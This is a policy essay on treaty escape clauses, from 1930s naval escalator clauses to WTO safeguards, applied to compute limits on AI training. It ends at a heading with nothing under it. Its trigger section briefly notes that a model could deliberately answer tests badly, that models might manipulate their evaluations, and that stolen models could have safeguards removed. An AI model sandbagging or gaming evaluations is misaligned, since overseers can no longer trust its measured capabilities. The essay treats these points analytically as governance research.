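This rule depended only on whether two governments had agreed to the 14-inch limit by a certain date, not on what anyone was building. The treaty already stated the limit that would apply if they hadn't. Even so, members spent months deciding how to ask. Japan had said in July 1936 that it had no intention of joining the treaty under present conditions, but Britain held that this didn't amount to refusing the 14-inch limit. American officials wanted to ask formally, while British officials preferred to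 finish their naval talks with Germany and the Soviet Union first. In December the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, concluded that only a formal and direct inquiry would produce a satisfactory answer.

According to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian, Britain planned to ask Japan to accept the 14-inch gun limit and to avoid building anything that would lead others to invoke the escalator clause. Britain feared that invoking the clause would bring down the whole treaty system. Japan refused the limit, so the maximum rose to 16 inches some months before the treaty took effect in July 1937.

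The larger limit helped the United States a great deal but barely helped Britain, which was in a hurry. In January 1936 Britain approved a schedule for two battleships in the first year and three in the second, according to the naval-history website Navy General Board. The shipyards started the first two on January 1, 1937, three months before the deadline. Guns and turrets take longer to make than most other parts of a battleship, so the navy had to choose their size well before then. Redesigning the ships for 16-inch guns would have delayed them by perhaps 18 months, while Germany and Italy were both rearming nearby. All five kept their 14-inch guns and were still being built in mid-1938, when Britain added two ships with 16-inch guns to its program, as the New Zealand Herald's *Naval Race* (1938) reported.

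The American navy started later and had prepared for either outcome. Its designers planned the first two new battleships around turrets with four 14-inch guns, but made it possible to install turrets with three 16-inch guns instead. The navy switched in 1937, too late to redesign the armor, which could protect the ships against 14-inch shells but not against shells as heavy as their own. Britain had pressed hardest for the smaller gun, and it was the only one of the three members to build new battleships with it.

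### Evidence about Japan's battleships

Article 25 of the same treaty dealt with actual ships. If a country outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired a vessel that broke certain limits, any member could depart from those limits as far as it thought its security required. It had to tell the others exactly what it intended and why, and they would then consult, with the aim of keeping any departures small. Three months after the first notice, every member would be free of the limits for the rest of the treaty's life unless they had agreed otherwise. The article named no new maximum. (The negotiators also declared, in Article 29, that nothing in the treaty should be a precedent for any future one.)

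In February 1938 the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the Commons of "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building, or intended to build, battleships and cruisers outside the limits. A member of Parliament mentioned battleships of 43,000 tons (Hansard, 1938), and Time magazine put the figure at 46,000. Britain, France and the United States had each written to Japan on February 5 that they would resume their freedom of action unless it gave explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded.

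Japan refused a week later. According to the text on ibiblio, it argued that merely exchanging information about ships would do nothing for fair disarmament without limits on total tonnage. Papers Past's *Details Refused* reported that Japan also saw no logic in assuming it was breaking the limits because it wouldn't supply information. A later dispatch, Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, gives the more practical reason that a country with a weaker navy cannot do without secrecy.

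The threat of larger Western ships did interest at least one Japanese official. The American report *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* describes a meeting of the three members around the start of March. Japan's ambassador, acting on his own initiative, had asked the British what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The British wanted Japan to state that it was not building ships outside the limits and had no present intention of doing so, give its maximum tonnages and gun calibers, and warn of any change beforehand. Japan would receive similar information in return, and nobody would have to publish the figures. The British weren't hopeful, and nothing came of it.

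The members now had to decide whether they could use a clause whose condition they couldn't prove. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted privately that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship outside the limits. The French government couldn't confirm one either. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London, doubted that the United States could certify that such a ship existed. According to *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*, Davis preferred Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstance affecting a member's security. But Article 26 released a member only from its building program for the current year. The navy wanted Article 25, which would remove the limits on size for as long as the treaty lasted.

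Hull settled the matter by treating Japan's silence as evidence. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed to write that Japan's refusal left members no alternative but to accept the reports. The members exchanged notices along these lines and published them on April 1.

The reports were right about the violation but greatly underestimated its size. Japan had started building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 and its sister ship, *Musashi*, in the last days of March 1938. Each displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. Japan's silence was a good clue in this case because it was hiding these ships. But a weak country may also keep quiet to hide how little it has, and members that reasoned as Hull did would then give up a limit unnecessarily.

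### How the members arrived at 45,000 tons

Article 25 named no new maximum, so the members had three months to agree on one, and the United States at first didn't want a new limit. At a meeting on April 12, the French worried that without one the continental navies would start building larger ships, not only battleships. The British needed a figure to give Germany and the Soviet Union, with which they had separate naval agreements. The American ambassador, Joseph Kennedy, reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that the British argued any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. They would have preferred 42,000 tons, according to a press dispatch in Papers Past.

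On May 3 Hull accepted the idea of a limit but set 45,000 tons as the lowest figure he could agree to. When the British tried again for less, Hull told the ambassador to offer them a choice between 45,000 tons and complete freedom for everyone. The three governments signed a protocol at 45,000 tons on June 30, as the three months ran out, and left the 16-inch gun limit unchanged. Duff Cooper, the minister responsible for the British navy, told the Commons that the figure was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest the governments could agree on, according to Hansard (1938).

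So the United States, which most wanted freedom, largely set the new limit, because the other members would have been worse off with no agreement. If the treaty had named a fallback for tonnage, as it did for guns, the Americans would not have had this leverage. But a fallback written in 1936 would have been a guess. The later 45,000-ton limit was also a guess, and it let members build ships only about three-quarters the size of *Yamato*.

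European navies also gained permission to build larger battleships because of what Japan was building in the Pacific. Germany signed a parallel protocol with Britain on the same day, and Britain expected the Soviet Union to follow. Kennedy reported that Britain also planned to delay ratifying a naval agreement with Poland until the Poles had accepted similar terms.

Most members had little reason to use the escape clause. Britain said it would build nothing over 40,000 tons for the present and asked the other European powers to do the same. France would stay at 35,000 tons as long as no continental power went higher, according to Papers Past's *New Battleships*. A commentator in Wairarapa Times-Age's *Naval Expansion* (1938) had argued that American battleships gave Britain no reason to build similar ones, since the British public had long considered war with America inconceivable. Rights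 to match another member's increase seem dangerous mainly between members that fear each other, as the United States and Japan did in 1936.

While the members were gathering rumors about an outsider, Germany was secretly breaking the old limit, which it had already promised Britain it would respect. It had declared its new battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but the ship under construction was more than 41,000.

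Article 25 let members give up one limit while keeping the rest. The American navy had wanted to escape the limits on every type of ship, even limits it had no plans to exceed. Davis wanted to escape only those on the types the United States was going to build, and his approach prevailed. The limits on aircraft carriers, cruisers and submarines stayed in place, as did the duty to exchange building plans.

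No one can say how long the new limit would have lasted. Britain started two battleships of about 40,000 tons in the summer of 1939 and stopped work on them that autumn, after war broke out. Article 24 allowed a member at war to suspend any of its obligations. The United States didn't start its first 45,000-ton battleship until June 1940. The members had been rearming since before the treaty took effect, and with Japan, Germany and Italy all preparing for war, they would probably have built larger ships whatever the treaty allowed. The clause may have kept the United States in a treaty it would otherwise have left, or it may equally have had no practical effect.

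### Latin America's suspension rule

The Treaty of Tlatelolco provides that "the rise of a new power possessing nuclear weapons" suspends the treaty for members that request it. The suspension lasts until the new power formally promises to respect the nuclear-free zone. The naval clauses had no equivalent. Once members had departed from a limit under Article 25, nothing Japan did could restore it, so Japan had less to gain from changing course.

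A nuclear test is also much easier to detect than the size of a half-built battleship, although a country can acquire a bomb without openly testing one, as Israel is thought to have done.

No state appears ever to have requested a suspension. The rule could not apply until the treaty was in force for the entire region, which happened in 2002. North Korea is the only new nuclear power since then. Its bomb posed little threat to Latin America and gave no government there an obvious reason to want nuclear weapons.

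Probably no member could have used the rule anyway. It applies only to states that, when they ratified, kept the condition that every nuclear power must first promise to respect the zone. Most members waived that condition, which let the treaty start early but removed their right to a suspension.

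## How could an AI limit be lifted automatically when an outsider crosses a threshold?

None of the AI proposals described so far has a suspension trigger like the naval escalator clauses of the 1930s. A drafter who wanted one might start with a rule that if an outsider trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, each member may train up to the outsider's level for the next six months. Before members could use it, negotiators would have to settle how anyone learns of the run, who examines the evidence and how sure they must be. They would also have to decide what happens to the members' new models when the six months end.

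An outsider trigger would do as badly as a withdrawal clause on Finke's test of accuracy, because a rival's large training run doesn't make AI safer to develop. The trigger protects members from falling behind, so negotiators should judge it by how well it does that and how much danger it adds.

### What to measure

Members could watch an outsider's chips, its data centers' electricity use, the computation it spends on training, or the performance of its finished models.

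| Measure | How members could observe it without inspectors | When it gives warning | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Sales and customs records, smuggling investigations, informants | Often before construction starts | Buying through shell companies, or renting chips abroad |
| Data center power | Satellite and thermal images, grid connections, orders for transformers | During construction | Using many small sites, or a factory that already draws a lot of power |
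| Training compute | Estimates based on chips, speed and time, unless the developer publishes a figure | During the run at best | Publishing false figures, or using distillation to avoid much of the computation |
| Tested capability | Tests of a released model, but nothing if the model stays secret | After the model exists | Making the model answer badly on purpose, or training it on the test questions |

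Few companies make advanced chips, so members have a good chance of hearing about a large purchase before the buyer can use it. But the buyer may only want to run existing models for its banks and hospitals. A trigger based on chip purchases would then loosen the limit in response to ordinary business. It would also be the easiest trigger for a member to set off on purpose, because the members' own companies sell the chips.

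Electricity use is a useful signal only if the limit is high. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in 100 days takes about 300 H100s. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, they draw about 0.4 megawatts, which an ordinary office building can use. Satellites would easily spot a gigawatt site but would be very unlikely to find this one.

Training compute is the natural measure for the trigger, since the treaty limits it. But outsiders don't have to report it, and a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If new methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds, an outsider could match a 10^24 FLOP model with about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP and stay below a trigger set at 10^24.

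Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A trigger based on capability has the same problem, and could lift the limit only after the outsider had trained its model. Tests also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a widely used exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Scores can't go much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Members would need to replace the test every few years, and would probably argue each time about what score should lift the limit.

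A sensible clause would use these measures at different stages. A large chip purchase or a new power connection could require members to consult and collect more evidence. Only evidence of a training run or a finished model would raise the limit.

### The argument over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly over another possible yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.) The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a passage of *N* tokens:

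log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log(probability given to each token that actually came next)

A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.7 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token is about the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens, because e^0.7 is about 2. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they reach a stated milestone in monitoring AI behavior. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called for a series of such limits, with safeguards required before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

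Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP because it falls when developers find better pretraining methods as well as when they use more chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports roughly this argument from a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who was speaking in a personal capacity.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good answers and successful work. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o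 and o3, had about the same pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

A perplexity limit would therefore encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of those models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, especially once a cap gave companies a stronger reason to improve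 everything else.

Comparing different companies' models is difficult too. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token, according to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700, the one that divides it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, and the one that divides it into 1,400 has a loss of 0.50. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference.

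Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would look weaker than it was because it would predict ordinary text badly. They still think perplexity limits would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development.

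Perplexity would be much less useful as a trigger than as a limit on members. Calculating it requires the probabilities the model gives to each token, preferably from before reinforcement learning. Anyone can get these from a model with published weights, but members couldn't get them from an outsider's secret model. An outsider could also improve its models through reinforcement learning, without changing its pretraining, and never reach the threshold.

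### Who examines the evidence, and how sure must they be?

Most evidence about an outsider would come from the members' intelligence agencies. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would encourage members to look for dangerous AI projects in outsider states, but wouldn't oblige them to. Its technical body would depend largely on what governments chose to share. Agencies protect their sources, and a government that wants the limit lifted has a reason to share only the alarming reports. In 2003 the United States presented the UN Security Council with intelligence about Iraqi weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

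Even with full cooperation, the evidence can be hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an investigation that METR conducted with Anthropic's consent and extensive access to the company. Much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. A panel judging a hostile state's secret data center would know far less, and intelligence agencies would probably let it publish very little.

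Members could let experts from countries with no frontier developers decide whether the outsider has crossed the threshold, since those countries gain least from a higher limit. They could also invite the outsider to rebut the claim by admitting inspectors, though a refusal would prove little.

The treaty should also state how likely the violation must be before the limit rises. Let *p* be the probability that the outsider has crossed the threshold, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from missing a real one. Raising the limit does less expected harm than keeping it when

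*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If the two errors are equally bad, members should act once the crossing is more likely than not. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed crossing, they should wait until they are 75% sure. Governments would disagree about *F* and *M*, but it is better to argue about them while drafting the treaty than after satellite images suggest a crossing.

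### Automatic release, or a decision by a body?

An automatic trigger appeals to a state that fears being trapped by the limit, because no rival can veto the trigger. It works best with public facts, such as an outsider releasing a model that passes an agreed test. If the fact is disputed, someone has to settle it, and the trigger is no longer really automatic.

A body can weigh disputed evidence, but a member that benefits from the limit can stall the decision. Negotiators could reduce this problem by choosing what happens if the body fails to agree. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), a ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. An AI treaty could similarly raise the limit 30 days after an expert panel's finding unless the members unanimously rejected the finding. That would prevent one government from blocking the increase,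 but the outcome would depend heavily on the panel's judgment.

The closest provision in the draft by Scher and colleagues is an emergency power for the Director-General, who heads its technical body. When inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. In MIRI's shorter summary of the rule, the change stays in effect for 30 days unless the Council objects, so an objection could presumably end it sooner.

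The Director-General has this power because better methods make a fixed compute limit less safe over time. MIRI also mentions developments in outsider states as one reason to revise the thresholds, and the natural response would be to lower them. If 10^23 FLOP became enough to train a dangerous model, the Director-General could reduce the limit the same day.

Scher and colleagues evidently didn't intend the Director-General to use the emergency power to raise the limit, because their notes say that relaxing the thresholds requires consensus on the Council. But the clause covers changes to thresholds without giving a direction, so a government afraid of an outsider could argue for raising the limit on the grounds that keeping it posed a security risk. Raising it might not achieve much anyway, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any run above 10^22 FLOP. A clearer draft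 would say that the emergency power can only tighten the thresholds.

A 30-day trial period is reasonable for a lower limit, since members can restart the projects they paused, but far too long for a higher one. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed perform about 10^25 FLOP, enough for ten training runs at the original limit or one run ten times as large.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Harvard Kennedy School fellow Shlomit Wagman, who formerly ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes triggers for slowing AI development. Countries would agree in advance on warning signs and on which development steps must slow or pause when those signs appear. The signs might include AI taking over more AI research, models trying harder to manipulate their evaluations, or an unusual increase in compute. Neither country would have to trust the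 other's intentions, but cheating would have to be detectable and have consequences serious enough that complying made sense.

This works for countries inside the agreement, but Wagman's brakes couldn't stop an outsider that suddenly doubled its computing power. The same increase would set off a suspension trigger, which would let members speed up. A treaty with both rules would need to distinguish members from outsiders. A member's increase could trigger the brakes, while an outsider's could trigger consultation and tighter chip controls before anyone considered raising the limit.

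Several of the best signs are also visible only from inside a company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Members could require each other to report those figures, but they couldn't get them from a state that refuses inspectors.

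### What trade law adds

Trade law has a well-developed system for suspending part of a promise for a limited time. The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, in force since 1995, lets a country temporarily raise tariffs above its promised level if a surge of imports hurts a domestic industry. The country's authorities must first hold a public investigation and show that the imports have caused serious injury or threaten to. They can't count injury from other causes, and they must base any finding of a threat on facts rather than conjecture.

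The country may restrict imports only as far as necessary to prevent or remedy the injury. A safeguard can last up to four years at first and up to eight with extensions, or ten for a developing country. If it lasts more than a year, the country must relax it at regular intervals. After it ends, the country must generally wait at least as long as the safeguard lasted, with a minimum of two years, before using another on the same product.

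The country must also try to compensate exporters with trade concessions of similar value. If the two sides can't agree within 30 days, the exporters' governments may withdraw equivalent concessions, though in some cases they must wait three years first. This gives governments a reason not to use safeguards lightly.

Most of these rules would carry over to AI. A treaty could require published findings, allow only as much extra compute as the outsider's advance justified, set an end date and make members wait before using the trigger again. It could also require a member that trained a larger model to give other members supervised access to it. Retaliation would not carry over well. In trade, it reduces the exports of the country that imposed the safeguard, but the equivalent in AI would be to train another large model, which would increase the danger that the treaty was meant to reduce.

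Trade law also lets a government impose a provisional tariff for up to 200 days before its investigation ends, if delay would cause damage that is hard to repair. If the investigation doesn't confirm the injury, the government refunds importers.

### A trained model outlasts the suspension

When a trade safeguard ends, customs officers can return to the old tariff the next day. Governments can restore a compute limit just as quickly, but any models trained in the meantime will still exist, and so will whatever the researchers learned by training them.

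Even a correct decision to end a suspension can therefore come too late. In March 2002, President George W. Bush imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30% on steel. The WTO's appeals body ruled against them in November 2003, and Bush lifted them in December, about 21 months after they began. Foreign steelmakers got no compensation under WTO rules for the sales they had lost, but they could compete on the old terms again. If an AI limit were suspended for 21 months before a tribunal found the suspension unjustified, members could have trained several generations of models by then.

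A treaty could require members to delete those models, but nobody could be sure that no copies remained. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, has 671 billion weights. At one byte per weight, they fit on a portable drive. Before deleting such a model, a developer could also distill it into smaller ones that complied with the limit.

The treaty could instead let members keep the models, as the MIRI draft does for models that already exist when it takes effect. Each suspension would then permanently raise the level of AI that members have, even after the limit returned to its old figure. An outsider that had fallen behind again would have a new reason to catch up, and doing so could set off the trigger again.

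Letting members prepare for a large training run before lifting the cap would avoid part of this problem, because preparation is less permanent than a new model. They could assemble chips, prepare data and test their code on small models. If the alarm proved true, they could start a large run within days. If it proved false, they would have spent money and come closer to being able to break the limit, but would have no new frontier model.

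Members could also allow one specific project. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body approve supervised runs above the limit for purposes such as safety evaluations and medical technology, subject to either Council member's veto. A similar exception could cover a single model for defending members' computer networks. The United States and China would have to agree on who could use it, which seems difficult, but one jointly supervised model would be easier to control than a general suspension.

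### A run that may or may not be over the limit

Suppose members may train with up to 10^24 FLOP and suspect that an outsider has used more. Their agencies think the outsider ran between 250 and 500 H100s at 30% to 45% of full speed for 11 to 22 weeks. Each of these ranges spans no more than a factor of two, but multiplying the low figures gives about 5 × 10^23 FLOP and multiplying the high ones gives about 3 × 10^24, six times as much.

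Whether the limit rises depends on how the treaty words its standard of proof:

| The limit rises if | Result |
|---|---|
| The top of the range is above 10^24 | It rises |
| The middle of the range is above 10^24 | It rises, because the middle on a logarithmic scale is about 1.2 × 10^24 |
| A crossing is at least 75% likely | It depends on how analysts spread the probability |
| The bottom of the range is above 10^24 | It stays |

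Under the 75% rule, the limit rises if analysts treat every FLOP figure in the range as equally likely, because that gives a probability of 80%. It stays in place if they treat each doubling as equally likely, a common choice for quantities this uncertain, because that gives 61%. The evidence is the same and only the statistical assumption differs, so the treaty would need to specify the method as well as the percentage.

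Now suppose a false alarm raises the limit to 3 × 10^24 for six months, when the outsider really used only 5 × 10^23. A member that can put 10,000 H100s into training needs about nine days for a run at the new limit, so it could complete around twenty before the suspension ends. Each run would use six times as much compute as the outsider's. The members would have started a race that the outsider wasn't in, and restoring the limit wouldn't undo it.

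Suppose instead that the outsider used 3 × 10^24, but the treaty lifts the limit only if the bottom of the range is above it. The members stay at 10^24 until the evidence becomes clear, say when the outsider releases its model four months later. During those months, the outsider has a model trained with three times as much compute as theirs, which could matter a great deal if it uses the model for cyberattacks. But the members need only nine more days of computing to match the outsider's run, plus time to prepare the data and test the result.

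With a limit this low and a large advantage in hardware, members can recover from a missed alarm much more easily than from a false one, so they should ask for strong evidence. Catching up takes longer when the limit is high. If a run at the limit kept a member's largest data center busy for three months, a run three times as large would take nine, and waiting for certainty could leave the member behind for more than a year.

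A smaller first step would reduce both risks. If members raised the limit only to the middle estimate, 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a false alarm would let them use just over 20% more compute. If the outsider had really used 3 × 10^24, its run would still be about two and a half times as large as the largest run members were allowed, but they could raise the limit again when the evidence improved.

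## What if the outsider advanced by stealing a member's model?

Suppose the third state's hackers break into an American company and copy the weights of a model trained at the limit. The outsider now has a model as good as the members' without training anything, so a trigger based on FLOP would not go off. Copying the weights might take hours, or weeks if the hackers work slowly to avoid detection, while even Finke's short notice period lasts four months. An entry-into-force condition wouldn't help either, because a state that looked harmless when the treaty began could still steal a model later.

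In principle, a right to withdraw covers theft. Theft is a clearer ground for leaving than a half-built data center, because it has already happened, while the harm from the data center is still to come. It also plainly relates to the subject of a treaty on frontier models. The member wouldn't need to know who stole the model. But a government might not want to cite it as a reason, since doing so would tell the thief that the theft had been discovered.

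### What a thief can do with the weights

An outsider that stole a model would need chips to run it. DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least nine chips. In practice that means two eight-chip servers, or about $500,000 of chips at 2025 prices. One copy can handle many requests at once, which might be enough for a military hacking unit. Running a thousand copies, to automate research or run a national AI industry, would take around 16,000 chips.

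MIRI relies on this difference. It expects outsiders with few chips to be unable to run existing high-end models at a competitive cost, and notes that their chips will gradually wear out. This is much less reassuring about misuse than about economic competition. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and redistribute it.

A stolen model brings the outsider up to the members' level, but the outsider has to improve it to get ahead. Doubling the stolen model's training compute would take as many chips as training a new model at the agreement's limit. That means a few hundred H100s for about three months under a limit as low as MIRI's, and thousands under a much higher one. The outsider would also need engineers who could continue someone else's work, perhaps without the original data and code.

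The stolen weights would also make distillation easier. A company can hide its model's reasoning from customers and close suspicious accounts, but neither measure works against someone who has a copy of the model.

Stealing the best American model would have saved a leading Chinese company roughly seven months, which is the American lead over China that both Finke and Epoch AI estimate. Epoch AI's figure is an average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *AI Security Priorities* puts the possible loss at years of advantage, which seems plausible if the thief starts further behind.

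In an open race, a stolen model soon falls behind newer ones. An agreement that limits training compute slows the members' progress, so a stolen model stays close to the frontier for longer. This makes each theft more valuable, so members should spend more on security after they sign than before.

### How secure are frontier models now?

No thefts of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and none appears to have become public since. The report describes security as uneven across the industry and possibly inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

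The usual measure of security against model theft is the five-level scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND defined in 2024. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the top two levels are meant to stop attacks by states. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3, which would leave them exposed to the outside states that worry treaty members. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that the size of model weights makes them harder to move out of a data center than customer records, though compression reduces that protection.

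Anthropic seems to regard its own security as unfinished. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of the weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the delay.

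The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has occurred. The Washington Times (2024) reported that a security official at one AI lab wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. The Gladstone AI consultants who heard this were baffled that anyone expected spies to show off what they had taken. Banerjee, in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, likewise argues that a thief wouldn't profit from offering a stolen model to the public. Banerjee also discusses hiding a passphrase in a model so that its developer could recognize a copy, but the developer would first need access to that copy.

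If a treaty clause sets a deadline that runs from the date of a theft, that deadline could easily pass before anyone knows about the theft. In November 2026, researchers found that attackers had been stealing customers' prompts for months, unnoticed, from three companies that run AI models for others, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Those were smaller thefts, and frontier developers presumably guard their weights more closely.

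### Distillation

Distillation gives the outsider less than theft does, but there is far more evidence that it happens. On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China would be a member of the agreement imagined here, but an outsider could use the same methods.

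The advisory lists which models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. It describes fraudulent accounts, resellers that hid where requests came from, and prompts designed to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness," but did not accuse the government of directing them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

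Sources disagree about how much these companies gained from distillation. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called it "the core" of the companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Their comments appear in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents.

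In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, breaks down the total. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges, too few in Lambert's view to make much difference to its next model. Moonshot had 3.4 million and MiniMax 13 million, which he estimates at 150 to 400 billion tokens together. That is enough to noticeably improve the later stages of a model's training, but he doubts that it was crucial.

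Distillation, or training on another model's answers, may help an outsider less than it once did, because the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, where another model's answers can't replace a model's own attempts. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* concludes that distillation is most useful for giving a model a start in an unfamiliar field, and that its importance is declining. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that losing access to American models wouldn't slow Chinese companies much.

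Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could shrink that gap several-fold without closing it, though the evidence is patchy. The results depend a lot on the size of the model being trained. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Of the models trained on its outputs, one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI notes that copying mainly helps a developer catch up, and that a developer needs its own innovations to overtake the leaders.

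The sceptics have the better case so far. The advisory shows that the companies took a lot of material, but this doesn't establish how much their models improved. Lambert, who has trained models on this kind of data, describes plausible limits to what it can do.

Distillation would also be a poor reason to invoke an escape clause. It isn't illegal, and everyone negotiating a treaty today would know about it, so a member could hardly call it an extraordinary event. A suspension trigger based on it might be met on the treaty's first day. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers also build products on Chinese open models, so it would be difficult to say who was copying whom. A member whose companies sell access to their best models can also reduce the problem by limiting those sales.

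### Should a theft release members from the limit?

The argument for release is that members can't hold back while a state that accepts no limits builds on their work, and they may not be able to tell how far it has got. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military. Even people who want AI development to stop make some allowance for this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for a pause and an international deal. But if talks failed and China were determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China."

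Lifland is discussing a superpower rival with no deal in place. A smaller outsider with a stolen model is less threatening, and releasing members from the limit could make that outsider stronger, because it could also steal their new models, which would be protected by the same defenses that had just failed.

Suppose members respond to a theft by finishing a better model every six months, and the outsider steals each one four months after it is finished. The members would then be ahead for four months out of every six. But within two years the outsider would have three new generations of models, none of which it could have trained itself. If the members had stayed at the limit, the outsider would have only the first model it stole, plus any improvements it could make.

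The best response depends on how many chips the outsider has. If it has few, stealing the members' next model is probably its quickest way to advance, so they would do better to fix their security than to train that model. If it has enough for large training runs, members who stay at the limit could fall behind, but they would still need better security before they trained anything worth stealing.

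A clause that lifted the limit after a theft would also reward carelessness. A company that wanted to train larger models would have less reason to pay for strong security if a theft would allow it to train them. A government that wanted the limit gone could neglect its companies' defenses and wait for a theft, which would be cheaper and easier to deny than supplying an outsider with chips. The government could even invent a theft, since other members would have trouble checking the company's records. If the clause released every member, bad security at one American company would free Chinese companies too.

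If negotiators tried to fix this by releasing every member except the victim, no victim would report a theft. The treaty depends on members admitting thefts quickly, so it should neither reward nor punish the admission itself.

### What a theft clause could require instead

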